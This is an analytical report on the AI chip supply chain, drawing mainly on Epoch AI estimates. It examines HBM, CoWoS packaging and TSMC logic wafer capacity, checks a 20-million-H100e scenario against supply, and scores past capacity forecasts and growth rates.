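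The check needs gigabytes, so the market's dollar value has to be converted using a price per GB. Epoch AI values the older HBM2E at $12 to $15 per GB. At those prices the 2025 market was 2.3 to 2.9 billion GB, or less if HBM3E cost more. For 2026, Chiam and colleagues' figures imply HBM demand of about 4.3 billion GB. Demand can exceed supply in a shortage, so 4.3 billion GB is best treated as a ceiling on 2026 supply.

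### Epoch AI's component model

Epoch AI combines these supply estimates with its data on chip sales to calculate how much of each input Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four largest US accelerator designers, used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

It starts from the number of chips each company sold and moves their inputs back in time. Packaging and memory have a delay of eight weeks, so it assigns two-thirds of those inputs to the quarter before the sale and the rest to the quarter of the sale. Logic has a delay of ten weeks, so it assigns 77 percent to the earlier quarter. It counts logic wafers when TSMC finishes them, because TSMC's revenue comes from finished wafers, and counts packaging when a chip enters the line, because analysts measure line capacity.

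Sales data exclude chips that have been built but not sold, so Epoch AI adds inventory. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, from raw materials to finished chips. Epoch AI assigns 70 to 80 percent of that to GPUs and divides by the estimated manufacturing cost of a chip to estimate the number of chips. It also adds back 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that Nvidia built for China and could not sell after the US restricted exports in April 2025. Google and Amazon don't show chip inventory on their balance sheets in a usable way, so Epoch AI projects their early 2026 production to estimate what was already in progress at the end of 2025.

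Finally, Epoch AI uses the formulas from the previous sections to calculate the inputs the chips need, and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It gives each uncertain quantity, such as a yield or a wafer price, a low, middle and high value, then repeatedly draws a random value for each and calculates the result. The median result is the estimate, and the spread shows the uncertainty. In the shorter analysis where Epoch AI describes its sampling, it draws each quantity independently, so errors tend to cancel out. The true uncertainty would be wider if several assumptions were wrong in the same direction.

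| Input | Four designers, 2025 | Nvidia, 2024 | Nvidia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, by value | about 90% | 46% | 69% |
| CoWoS wafers | about 87% | 53% | 59% |
| Advanced logic wafers (N3 and N5) | about 10% | 5% | 7% |

The quarterly figures show a change during 2025 that the yearly figures don't. The four designers used 98 percent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025, then 83 to 86 percent for the rest of the year. Their share of HBM was 64 to 68 percent throughout 2024 but reached 92 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 97 percent in the fourth.

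Epoch AI's shorter analysis has slightly different shares for 2025: more than 90 percent for both HBM and CoWoS, and about 12 percent for logic. It compares total use for the year with supply from an earlier window. For logic, that window runs from September 2024 to August 2025, when TSMC and its rivals made 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, compared with 3.8 million in calendar 2025. The smaller supply makes the same use look like a larger share, so calculations should take need and supply from the same version.

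Epoch AI's estimates of use agree well with other analysts'. JPMorgan put Nvidia's CoWoS use in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000, and AMD's in 2025 at 52,000, compared with 55,000. TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68 percent, one point below Epoch AI's estimate. The largest gap is for Google. Epoch AI attributed 81,000 wafers to Google's TPUs in 2025, and JPMorgan attributed 96,000 to Broadcom, but JPMorgan's count may include chips that Broadcom helps design for companies other than Google. The agreement supports Epoch AI's estimates, but less strongly if the analysts rely on the same supply-chain contacts.

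### What the model leaves unexplained

Epoch AI labels whatever supply it cannot assign to the four designers "Other". This remainder can include smaller designers' chips, idle capacity, parts that suppliers are holding, and error. In the simulation for 2025 as a whole, the four designers' use almost never exceeds the supply of CoWoS, and it exceeds the supply of HBM about 5 percent of the time. The full-year remainders are therefore probably real, but those for single quarters are less reliable.

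In the last quarter of 2024 the HBM remainder rose to 36 percent, or $2.65 billion, probably because Chinese companies were buying ahead of US export controls that took effect in December. SemiAnalysis believes Samsung exported seven million stacks to them that month, which would have cost $1.3 to $1.7 billion. By the next quarter the remainder had fallen to 15 percent.

This stockpile also gives a rough idea of Chinese production. Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron can make HBM at commercial scale, according to the research firm Omdia (Cyprus Mail, *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says*, 2026), so Chinese accelerators have depended heavily on memory bought before the controls. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so seven million stacks would be enough for 1.75 million chips. If the whole $2.65 billion went to China at $12 to $15 per GB, there would be enough memory for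 about 3 million. An Ascend 910B is slower than an H100, so even that stockpile is equivalent to less than 3 million H100e, compared with 20 million in the running example. The true total could be higher, because Chinese firms also bought HBM earlier, may have obtained some despite the controls, and are trying to make their own. Chinese foundries make Huawei's AI chips on older processes than the N3 and N5 that Epoch AI counts, so their output should be added to world supply separately. Nvidia chips built for China use the same inputs as everyone else's, and a scenario about American companies should leave them out. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably meant for Chinese customers.

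### Supply in late 2026 and plans to 2028

In January 2026 TSMC's management told analysts that its own wafer supply, not electricity, was the main limit on AI, according to StatementDog. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its N3 lines above their rated capacity in the second half of the year, partly by moving some manufacturing steps to other fabs. TSMC could not install more machines because it had run out of cleanroom space. Its yearly investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began.

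TSMC is adding N3 capacity, but most of it will arrive too late for 2027. According to 张, a new fab in Tainan, Taiwan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027, and a second fab in Arizona in the third quarter. Another in Tainan should follow in the first half of 2028, and one in Japan by the end of 2028. Chiam and colleagues expected AI's share of N3 output to reach 86 percent in 2027. That would leave few wafers to take from phones, so further growth would have to come almost entirely from new capacity.

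Converting N5 tools to N3 also leaves less capacity for Blackwell, which uses N5. N2 and its successor A16 can't make Rubins, but N2 will help indirectly by drawing phone chips away from N3. TSMC expects its yearly N2 capacity to more than double in 2027, and the combined capacity of N2 and A16 to grow 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028, which would nearly triple it. By comparison, TSMC expects demand for AI accelerator wafers to grow 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, or about 82 percent a year, according to TrendForce.

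In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei said the packaging shortage "limits my customers' growth". He even welcomed Intel's rival packaging technology, EMIB-T, because customers who package elsewhere can still buy TSMC's wafers. TSMC earns most of its money from wafers, so it has little reason to exaggerate a packaging shortage that holds back wafer sales.

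HBM is effectively sold out. Micron cannot meet all its customers' demand, and Omdia expects shortages of HBM, advanced packaging and leading-edge logic to last until at least 2027. If a scenario needs more HBM than forecasters already expect, the extra must come from new plants, wafers now used for ordinary DRAM, or another accelerator maker's allocation.

### The running example against supply

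The table shows the percentage of a year's world supply that the example's 20 million H100e would need. Each row assumes all the chips are of one type. The logic column compares the need with the node's total output for all buyers. It includes the CPUs and switches that go with B300s and Rubins.

| Chips and year of supply | Logic wafers | Packaging wafers | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, 2024 | 35% | 250% | 120–150% |
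| B300s, 2025 | 26% | 86% | 90–110% |
| B300s, 2026 | 26% | 46% | 59% |
| Rubins, 2026 | 26% | 33% | 19% |

Memory is the input that would run out first in the running example of 8 million B300s, or 20 million H100e. The example would have used about all the world's HBM in 2025. In 2026 it would use about 59 percent, or more if supply falls short of the 4.3 billion GB that customers want, so factories could make the chips that year. At 59 percent, the 2026 HBM supply would be enough for about 34 million H100e if all of it went into B300s.

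The binding input moves down the table because chips and factories changed at different times. At the end of 2023, TSMC could process about 14,500 CoWoS wafers a month. The H100 needed CoWoS packaging, and almost no other product had created enough demand for large packaging lines, so packaging fell furthest short of demand in 2024. TSMC more than doubled this capacity that year and nearly doubled it again in 2025.

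By then Nvidia was moving from the B200 to the B300, which needs 50 percent more HBM but no more logic or packaging. B300s made up 63 percent of Nvidia's unit sales by the last quarter of 2025, when the four designers' share of HBM reached 97 percent. Memory's share of component costs also rose, from 52 percent at the start of 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Rubin reverses the effect, because it needs less than a third as much HBM for the same 20 million H100e. But its dies use N3, and Google, Amazon and phone makers are also competing for those wafers. The 26 percent in the table understates the problem, because AI companies can't buy every N3 wafer. If they get 60 percent of the 1.5 million wafers, or 900,000, the example needs 43 percent of their share, compared with 33 percent of packaging, so logic runs out first.

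That result depends on the estimate of N3 output. If TSMC and its rivals make 2.2 million N3 wafers in 2026, as the revenue method would allow, the example needs only about 30 percent of AI's share, and packaging is slightly tighter. These estimates can't show whether N3 or packaging runs out first, which may be why industry reports ranked N3 first in March and Wei pointed to packaging in July. Memory still matters, because Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026.

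Mixing the two generations lowers the largest share needed of any one input, because they use different logic lines. If B300s and Rubins each supply 10 million of the 20 million H100e, the example needs about 39 percent of the year's HBM, 40 percent of packaging and 22 percent of AI's N3 wafers. The highest share is then 40 percent, compared with 59 percent for B300s alone and 43 percent for Rubins alone. A check that converts a scenario's whole output into a single chip can therefore make it look harder to manufacture than it would be. A check that uses a realistic mix has to add up each input's use across the chips before dividing by supply.

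## How accurate forecasts of packaging and memory capacity have been

Checking almost any scenario requires supply figures for 2027 and 2028, which are forecasts. Enough time has passed to compare similar forecasts from 2023 and 2024 with what happened. The error ratio is the outcome divided by the forecast, so a ratio of 2 means capacity was twice the forecast, and a ratio below 1 means the forecast was too high.

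### CoWoS

The outcomes used here are the midpoints of Epoch AI's year-end estimates: 14,500 wafers a month in 2023, 37,500 in 2024 and 70,000 in 2025. The estimates' ranges extend 7 to 10 percent either side of the midpoint.

The largest miss was a forecast from August 2023. Bajarin (2026), in *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough*, reviews old forecasts by his own firm, Creative Strategies, and by others. A firm he does not name expected the whole industry to have capacity for 25,000 to 30,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2025, and saw little chance that packaging would hold back AI chips after 2024. TSMC's reported capacity alone was 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, about 2.5 times the forecast. Bajarin gives a ratio of 2.7 to 3.2 because he compares the forecast with a later one of more than 80,000, which TSMC did not reach.

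Other forecasts from 2023 were for the end of 2024, and most reached English readers second- or third-hand. The lowest came from the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Accelerates Expansion of Advanced Packaging Facilities*. TrendForce's *CoWoS Demand Surges* (2023) reports Morgan Stanley's estimate via the Taiwanese site TechNews, and its *CoWoS Production Surges at TSMC* (2023) reports JPMorgan's via the Commercial Times. The most accurate, from UDN News, appears in TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS Demand Surges from NVIDIA, Apple, AMD, Broadcom, Marvell* (2023).

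In October 2024 TSMC told investors that its CoWoS capacity would double in both 2024 and 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024; full text reposted by btarunr on TechPowerUp). TrendForce also cited a forecast by the Taiwanese outlet MoneyDJ of 80,000 wafers a month for 2025. Earlier that month TechPowerUp had given a lower figure of 65,000.

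| Forecast made | Forecaster | For | Wafers a month | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | DIGITIMES, in Tom's Hardware | end of 2024 | 14,500–16,600 | 2.4 |
| August 2023 | Morgan Stanley, in TrendForce | end of 2024 | 25,000 | 1.5 |
| August 2023 | JPMorgan, in TrendForce | end of 2024 | 28,000–30,000 | 1.3 |
| November 2023 | UDN News, in TrendForce | 2024 | 35,000 | 1.1 |
| August 2023 | Unnamed firm, in Bajarin | 2025 | 25,000–30,000 | 2.5 |
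| October 2024 | TSMC, in TrendForce | end of 2025 | 58,000 (two doublings from the end of 2023) | 1.2 |
| October 2024 | TechPowerUp | 2025 | 65,000 | 1.1 |
| October 2024 | MoneyDJ, in btarunr | 2025 | 80,000 | 0.9 |
| January 2025 | Unnamed model, in Bajarin | end of 2025 | over 80,000 | under 0.9 |

Every forecast from 2023 was too low. The later ones miss by 20 percent or less, and some of them are too high.

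TSMC's guidance is hard to score because the company didn't specify what would double. Doubling the end-2023 rate twice gives 58,000. But capacity had already more than doubled by the end of 2024, and doubling the end-2024 rate gives 75,000, slightly above the outcome. CoWoS capacity over the whole year slightly more than doubled in 2025, in line with the guidance.

A second check uses JPMorgan's 2023 analysis, which expected TSMC to supply Nvidia with 4.1 to 4.2 million H100s in 2024. At 28 H100s per wafer, that would require about 150,000 packaging wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000, or 1.25 times as many, which is close to the ratio of 1.3 for JPMorgan's capacity forecast.

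It is too early to judge the forecasts for the end of 2026. Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), citing a July DIGITIMES report, says that TSMC first planned for 110,000 wafers a month and would end up above 130,000. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast from 100,000 to between 120,000 and 130,000 in November 2025, according to Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025). The Japanese bank Mizuho raised its forecast from 120,000 to 140,000 in July 2026, the Taiwanese site TechNews reported. In October 2024, MoneyDJ reported an original expectation of 100,000 to 120,000 for 2026, which strong demand could lift to between 140,000 and 150,000. If 130,000 is right, the original expectation in MoneyDJ's report was low by a factor of about 1.2, the updated one was about 10 percent too high, and TechPowerUp's "at least 80,000" was low by a factor of up to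 1.6. These ratios could still change, since Epoch AI's range for the end of 2026 is 90,000 to 110,000.

Longer-range forecasts have been less accurate. DIGITIMES' research arm forecast in August 2024 that TSMC's CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 50 percent a year from 2023 to 2028. Growth of 50 percent a year would bring capacity to about 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, a level TSMC now seems likely to pass two years early.

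### High-bandwidth memory

Memory forecasts are harder to score because most are in dollars. Micron's are the most useful because they cover all suppliers. In September 2024 the company told investors that the HBM market would exceed $25 billion in 2025. It raised that forecast to more than $30 billion in December and more than $35 billion in March 2025.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | HBM market in 2025 | Outcome ÷ forecast |
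|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SK hynix's growth rate, applied to the 2024 market | $29 billion | 1.2 |
| September 2024 | Micron | over $25 billion | up to 1.4 |
| December 2024 | Micron | over $30 billion | up to 1.2 |

The outcome, about $35 billion, is also Micron's figure, so this compares the company's forecast with its own estimate, though Epoch AI notes that Goldman Sachs arrived at $36 billion. Micron has also revised its estimate of the 2024 market, from $16 billion in December 2024 to about $18 billion later.

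SK hynix's forecast of 60 percent annual growth over the medium to long term is for demand, probably measured in revenue. In the same period, an analyst firm forecast that HBM volume would grow 45 percent a year from 2023 to 2028. The HBM market nearly doubled in value in 2025, so if volume grew only 45 percent, the price per gigabyte must have risen by about a third.

Micron has also brought forward its most quoted milestone. In December 2024 it expected the HBM market to exceed $100 billion by 2030, and a year later it expected the market to reach that size around 2028. Until 2028 this counts as a revision. The 2024 forecast would count as a miss only if the market did reach $100 billion around then.

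Forecasts of total memory revenue look much worse. According to Bajarin, a public forecast from late 2023 put 2024 memory sales at about $130 billion, but they came to $165 billion. Another, published in 2024, put 2026 sales at about $214 billion, but his firm now expects $550 to $570 billion. Most of that gap comes from higher prices. Constantin (2026), in *Micron's revenue quadrupled*, reports that Micron's quarterly revenue reached $41 billion, four times the figure a year earlier, with a gross margin above 81 percent, though no memory maker quadrupled its factories in a year. Bajarin's firm expects revenue across the whole chip industry to grow about 260 percent between 2025 and 2028, while the number of chips sold grows only 25 to 30 percent. The 2.6-fold miss in memory revenue is therefore a very poor guide to how far forecasts underestimated memory output.

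### Misses in the other direction

In January 2025 several analysts reported that Nvidia was sharply cutting its CoWoS-S orders. Jensen Huang replied that Nvidia was moving to CoWoS-L and needed more packaging in total, and TSMC's C.C. Wei dismissed the reports as rumour. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used twice as many CoWoS wafers in 2025 as in 2024, which supports Huang. The reports were partly right about CoWoS-S, which was in surplus by the middle of 2025, but lowering a forecast of TSMC's total capacity because of them would have made it less accurate.

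Samsung had a real shortfall in HBM3E. In May 2024 Reuters reported that Samsung's HBM was failing Nvidia's tests because of heat and power consumption. In July Samsung told investors that it expected HBM3E to make up about 60 percent of its HBM sales by the fourth quarter. Korean newspapers did not report that the twelve-die version had passed until September 2025, about a year and a half after Samsung announced that version. A customer can't use a memory stack in an accelerator until it has qualified the stack, so counting Samsung's production capacity would have overstated the memory available to Nvidia throughout that period.

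Total HBM sales also fell briefly, from $7.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025, according to estimates by Epoch AI, which also mentions reports of lower shipments. Sales had grown 53 percent in the last quarter of 2024, so a forecast that assumed the same growth for the next quarter would have been $11.5 billion, about 77 percent too high.

Predictions of when the packaging shortage would end are harder to judge. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said it would end in about 18 months, in early 2025. The shortage eased in the second quarter of 2025, so he was nearly right, but by July 2026 capacity was extremely tight again.

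### Epoch AI's 2024 projection

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) is the best-known attempt to forecast the whole chain. It examined whether limits on electricity, chips, data or communication delays would prevent the computing power used for the largest training runs from continuing to grow about fourfold a year. For chips, it combined forecasts of packaging, memory and wafer output to project how many H100e one developer could devote to a training run by 2030. The median was 100 million, with an 80 percent interval of 20 million to 400 million.

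| Quantity | Assumption in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS capacity | 60% growth a year through 2026, from 33,000–35,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 | 87% growth in 2025; about 86% in 2026 if TSMC reaches 130,000 |
| HBM | 45% growth a year in volume, 60% in demand | 94% growth in value in 2025 |
| N3 and N5 wafer output | 5–20% growth a year | 53% growth in 2025 |
| AI chip production, in dies | 30–100% growth a year | logic wafers for the four largest US designers slightly more than doubled in 2025 |

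The last two outcomes come from Epoch AI's newer component estimates, which put world output of N3 and N5 wafers at 2.5 million in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. The four designers used about 7 percent of the 2024 total and 10 percent of the 2025 total. Higher wafer prices may account for some of the apparent growth. The 2024 study's starting figure for TSMC's yearly output, 2.2 million wafers, matches the newer estimate for 2024.

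The growth assumptions were all too low for the first full year, and the one for logic wafers was the furthest off. The projected range has held up better. It describes what one developer could use for training, so it can't be compared directly with the world's stock of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. The study assumed that a single developer might own 10 to 40 percent of the world's chips and use 80 percent of them for training. If the developer owned 20 percent, using 100 million H100e for one run would imply a world stock of about 625 million.

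The stock would have to double every year for five years to grow from 21 million at the end of 2025 to the median of 625 million. It tripled in 2025. If yearly additions kept growing 2.5-fold, the stock would pass 625 million during 2029, so the median looks somewhat low, but only by about a year. The bottom of the interval implies a stock of 125 million, which the same trend would reach in late 2027. The top of the interval is twenty times the bottom, and the interval had to be wide for the projection to hold up when its assumptions were this far off.

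The study correctly predicted that packaging and memory would be the first limits on chip production. It raised the possibility that AI chips might one day take over TSMC's most advanced lines, but left that out of its main projection and assumed that AI would use about 20 percent of leading-edge wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate AI's 2026 share of wafers at just under 60 percent for N3 alone.

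### Why the forecasts missed

Suppliers have tended to deliver more than they promised. In 2024 TSMC announced plans to expand packaging by 60 percent a year through 2026, and expected demand for AI servers to grow 50 percent a year for five years. Epoch AI used both figures, and both were too low. In October 2025, when analysts asked about capacity for 2026, TSMC said it was still trying to narrow the gap with demand and would update its numbers the following year, according to the Chinese-language summary in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. A company that builds too much pays for idle plant, so its guidance probably reflects orders it is sure of. Its plans also seem to grow as orders arrive, as in the rise from 110,000 to 130,000.

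Many forecasters treat demand as a forecast of capacity. This made forecasts too low in 2023, because nobody expected so much demand. Bajarin describes one from March of that year that counted 40 to 60 large models companies might build over the next one to two years and calculated how many GPUs they would need. It left out most of the chips that would later run the models for customers. During a shortage, the same method makes forecasts too high, because factories deliver less than customers want. JPMorgan put the CoWoS shortfall at 20 to 30 percent in August 2023. If that was a share of demand, customers wanted 1.25 to 1.4 times what TSMC could supply, and a forecast that used demand as the supply figure would have been too high by that factor.

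The size of some misses depends on whether a forecast for "2025" means the year's average or its year-end rate. If the unnamed firm's 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month was an average, it should be compared with TSMC's 2025 average of about 54,000, and the ratio of actual to forecast capacity falls from 2.5 to 2.0. MoneyDJ's 80,000 was 14 percent above the year-end rate, but multiplying it by twelve gives 960,000 wafers for 2025, which is 48 percent more than TSMC's capacity over the year.

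Forecasts that look independent may have a single origin. Like MoneyDJ and the model in Bajarin's review, Morgan Stanley forecast 80,000 wafers a month in 2025, according to Wccftech's *TSMC's AI Chip Capacity Growth Ahead Of Schedule Says Morgan Stanley*. All three forecasts were too high by about the same amount, and they may have drawn on the same contacts among equipment makers or on one another's numbers. The 2027 figure of 200,000 appears in both Chen's article in DIGITIMES and Eastmoney's item, but the two were published on the same day and rest on the same report. An auditor who finds a number on five websites should trace each appearance to its original source and count the separate sources.

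### How wide a range to use

Equipment delivery times give a natural dividing line. Chen puts them at seven to nine months at least, so TSMC will normally have ordered most of the machines for capacity due within the year. Beyond that, a forecast depends on orders that nobody has placed. The record supports ranges of roughly this size for a year-end packaging rate:

| How far ahead | Multiply the forecast by |
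|---|---|
| Up to about a year | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| About two years | 0.65 to 1.7 |
| Three years or more | 0.5 to 2.5 |

The upper ends of the ranges come from the misses above, excluding those in the 2023 forecasts, which were made when the industry was just discovering how much packaging it needed. Only the last row allows for a miss as large as that year's. The lower ends are mostly judgement, because the record contains no year in which capacity fell far short of forecasts. The record has only about a dozen forecasts, and none covers a downturn.

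For HBM, 0.75 to 1.4 seems fair a year ahead if the forecast is in gigabytes. A forecast in dollars needs converting first.

TSMC's 200,000 wafers a month for the end of 2027 becomes a range of 160,000 to 260,000, which just includes the 240,000 to 260,000 that Eastmoney gives as the optimistic market view. The range for the whole year's output is narrower, because the starting level is partly known. If capacity starts 2027 at 130,000 wafers a month and grows steadily, the year's total is 1.7 to 2.3 million wafers, with a central figure of 2.0 million. If Epoch AI's lower estimate of about 100,000 a month for the end of 2026 is right, the bottom of that range drops to about 1.6 million.

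A scenario that needs 100 million H100e in one year, five times the running example's compute, would take about 2 million packaging wafers if all of it came from Rubins packaged in 2027, at seven packages per wafer. That is 85 to 125 percent of TSMC's possible output, not counting wafers for CPUs, so the check can't rule the scenario out on packaging alone. A scenario that needs 150 million H100e would take 3 million wafers and would fail the check even if TSMC's output reached the top of the forecast range.

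Raising every forecast by the factor by which earlier ones were too low would be a mistake, because the misses shrank as forecasters learned and several forecasts for 2025 were too high. Bajarin asks whether analysts are still not bullish enough, and analysts embarrassed by low forecasts have a reason to publish higher ones.

Percentage growth was also easier from a small base. TSMC added about 23,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2024 and 32,500 in 2025, and would add 60,000 in 2026 if it reaches 130,000. For the current 2028 forecast of 260,000 to be 2.5 times too low, TSMC would have to go from 130,000 at the end of 2026 to 650,000 two years later. The 520,000 it would add is four times its total capacity at the start of that period, and it would also need enough wafers and memory to fill the lines.

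Epoch AI's essay on lead times gives reasons to expect slower growth as projects get larger. It argues that investors prefer to raise spending in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns before the next step. Larger projects also take longer to build, so each step lasts longer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still finds that current trends could feasibly continue to the end of the decade, but lists shortages of chips or energy, and a change in investors' mood, among the most credible reasons they might not.

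## How fast chip manufacturing capacity has grown

Capacity forecasts for more than a year or two ahead depend on orders that nobody has placed yet, so checking a later scenario also requires growth rates for comparison. Published rates vary widely. For example, the world's capacity for all kinds of chips grows by about 6 percent a year, while TSMC more than doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2024. A scenario writer can find a precedent for almost any rate, so a reader needs to know what made each precedent possible.

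### Total capacity and the newest nodes

SEMI (2024), the chip industry's trade association, put growth in world wafer capacity at 5.5 percent in 2023 and forecast 6.4 percent for 2024. SEMI (2025) forecast growth of 6.6 percent for 2025, to the equivalent of 33.6 million 200 mm wafers a month. The AI boom has barely changed this pace. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) forecasts that capacity for 300 mm wafers, the size AI chips use, will grow 7 percent in 2026 and about 8 percent a year from 2027 to 2029. It forecasts a 31 percent rise in spending on equipment for 300 mm fabs in 2026. Capacity grows more slowly than spending because a year's purchases are small compared with what the industry has built over decades, and because some of the new machines upgrade existing lines.

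Most of the world's capacity cannot be used to make accelerators. Nodes of 7 nm and below made up only about 6.5 percent of SEMI's total for 2025, but their capacity is growing faster than the total, by 16 percent that year. In June 2025, SEMI (2025) forecast that capacity at these nodes would grow 14 percent a year, from 850,000 wafers (300 mm) a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028. More than 70 percent of the capacity added after 2025 would be at 2 nm and below.

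Epoch AI estimates that output of N3 and N5 wafers grew 53 percent in 2025, based on TSMC's revenue. SEMI's figure of 16 percent measures growth in installed capacity and includes 7 nm lines. Much of the gap could be explained by factories running fuller than in 2024 and customers paying more per wafer. Neither adds capacity, so 53 percent is a poor rate for projecting future capacity.

Capacity at individual TSMC nodes grows much faster in their early years. The table shows each node's capacity as a multiple of its capacity in the starting year. The N3 and N2 figures are TSMC's plans.

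| Node | Starting year | One year later | Two years later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 2018 | | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| N5 | 2020 | 2 | over 4 | |
| N3 | 2023 | 3 | | |
| N2 and A16 | 2026 | 1.7 | 2.9 | |

The two-year figure for N7 comes from an account of TSMC's 2020 symposium by Cadence, a chip-design software firm. *TSMC Manufacturing Update* (Frumusanu, 2021) reports that TSMC then planned to expand N7 capacity by only 14 percent in 2021, which gives the multiple of 4.0.

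TSMC expanded N5 capacity faster than it had planned. In 2020 it planned to reach a little over three times the starting capacity by 2022, and a year later it raised that to 3.5 times. By August 2022 it expected more than four times, according to *Taipei Times* (2022). SemiWiki's *How to Spend $100 Billion Dollars in Three Years* estimated in 2021 that N5 would reach 120,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, about 18 months after volume production began. Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 million N3 wafers for 2025, N3's third year, works out to about the same monthly rate.

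N3 started more slowly because, as Chiam and colleagues explain, its first version had yield problems and cost too much for the improvement it offered. TSMC then planned to triple N3 capacity in 2024, according to Taipei Times (2024). Growth has since slowed. Wafer counts suggest output rose only from 1.4 million in 2025 to about 1.5 million in 2026, although the revenue method gives a larger rise.

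TSMC expects N2's first-year output to be 45 percent above N3's, according to Taipei Times (2026), and plans to expand combined N2 and A16 capacity by 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028. Shilov (2026), in *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, calls the company's expansion plan unprecedented. It probably is in number of wafers, but the N2 ramp is slower in percentage terms than the N7 and N5 ramps were at the same age.

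Capacity has grown more slowly across nodes combined than at individual new nodes. TSMC's advanced capacity grew about 70 percent a year from 2018, when N7 had just entered production, to 2022. From 2020 to 2024, combined N7, N5 and N3 capacity grew about 25 percent a year. TSMC's total capacity, including old nodes, grew only 5 to 9 percent a year from 2021 to 2023, according to its 2022 annual report.

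More recently, Taipei Times reported that N3 capacity will grow about 25 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. That would triple capacity over five years, but TSMC had planned to triple N3 capacity in 2024 alone, so the rate may describe several advanced nodes together. If so, it matches the 25 percent rate for 2020 to 2024 and is the best available figure for how fast TSMC can expand a large base of advanced capacity over several years.

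### Packaging and memory

TSMC has raised its growth target for CoWoS capacity twice. In May 2024 it planned to expand capacity by 60 percent a year through 2026. A year later the target was 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2026, according to Taipei Times (2025). It is now more than 80 percent a year through 2027. TSMC plans faster growth, above 90 percent a year, for SoIC, which stacks dies directly on top of one another.

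Capacity growth averages 80 percent a year but slows over the period. The year-end estimates used earlier imply growth of about 160 percent in 2024, 87 percent in 2025 and 86 percent in 2026, then 54 percent in 2027 and 30 percent in 2028. The capacity added each year keeps rising until 2027, from 23,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 70,000, but the base rises faster. The figures from 2026 on are forecasts.

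For memory, the growth rate depends on the unit. In dollars, the HBM market grew 94 percent in 2025. In gigabytes, the estimates of 2.3 to 2.9 billion for 2025 and at most 4.3 billion for 2026 imply growth of at most 50 to 90 percent in 2026, depending on the 2025 estimate. Capacity for DRAM wafers, which HBM is made from, grows far more slowly. SEMI put that growth at 2 percent in 2023 and forecast 5 percent for 2024 and 7 percent for 2025. NAND capacity was flat in 2023, with forecast growth of 2 percent in 2024 and 5 percent in 2025.

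Memory makers keep fitting more bits on each wafer, so output in bits can grow faster than output in wafers. Moving wafers to HBM reduces this gain. If memory makers move a tenth of all DRAM wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, and HBM takes three times as many wafers per bit, total DRAM output in bits falls by 7 or 8 percent, which cancels about a year of growth in wafers.

### Where fast growth comes from

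All of these fast rates come from some mix of a small starting base, capacity taken from other products, and new factories. Only new factories can keep output growing indefinitely.

CoWoS grew so fast at first because it started from a small base. If TSMC reaches 200,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and keeps expanding that capacity by 80 percent a year, it would have almost 1.2 million a month at the end of 2030. Rubins need roughly as many logic wafers as packaging wafers, if Chiam and colleagues' estimate of Rubins per wafer is right. Filling that packaging capacity with Rubins would then take more than 80 percent of the capacity that SEMI forecasts for 2028 at 7 nm and below. CoWoS growth therefore has to slow towards the growth rate of logic wafer capacity long before the end of 2030.

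Much of the rise in AI's use of HBM came from taking capacity from other buyers. Epoch AI's cost estimates imply that the four largest US accelerator designers spent about $12 billion on HBM in 2024 and $32 billion in 2025, or 2.7 times as much. The whole market grew only 1.9-fold, and the rest of the increase came from the four designers' share rising from about two-thirds to 90 percent. Buying the rest of the 2025 market would raise their purchases by only about a tenth.

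Logic is at an earlier stage of the same process, but on N3, AI companies are close to exhausting what they can gain by outbidding other customers. If AI's share of N3 output rises from just under 60 percent in 2026 to 86 percent in 2027, as Chiam and colleagues expect, AI companies will get about 43 percent more wafers even if output doesn't grow. Taking the remaining 14 percent of output would then increase their supply by only another 16 percent.

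Converting a production line to a newer process also reduces capacity for the older one. According to Focus Taiwan, TSMC is getting some of its extra N3 capacity by converting N5 lines, so a scenario writer who counts those wafers as N3 growth should subtract them from the N5 supply.

New factories have no such ceiling, but they raise output more slowly. TSMC built an average of two a year from 2017 to 2019, four in 2022 and three in 2023, and planned seven for 2024, including packaging plants. TrendForce reports nine phases of fabs and packaging plants for 2026. Five fabs are starting N2 production in 2026, so new buildings account for much of N2's growth, although the percentage is also higher because N2 is growing from a small base.

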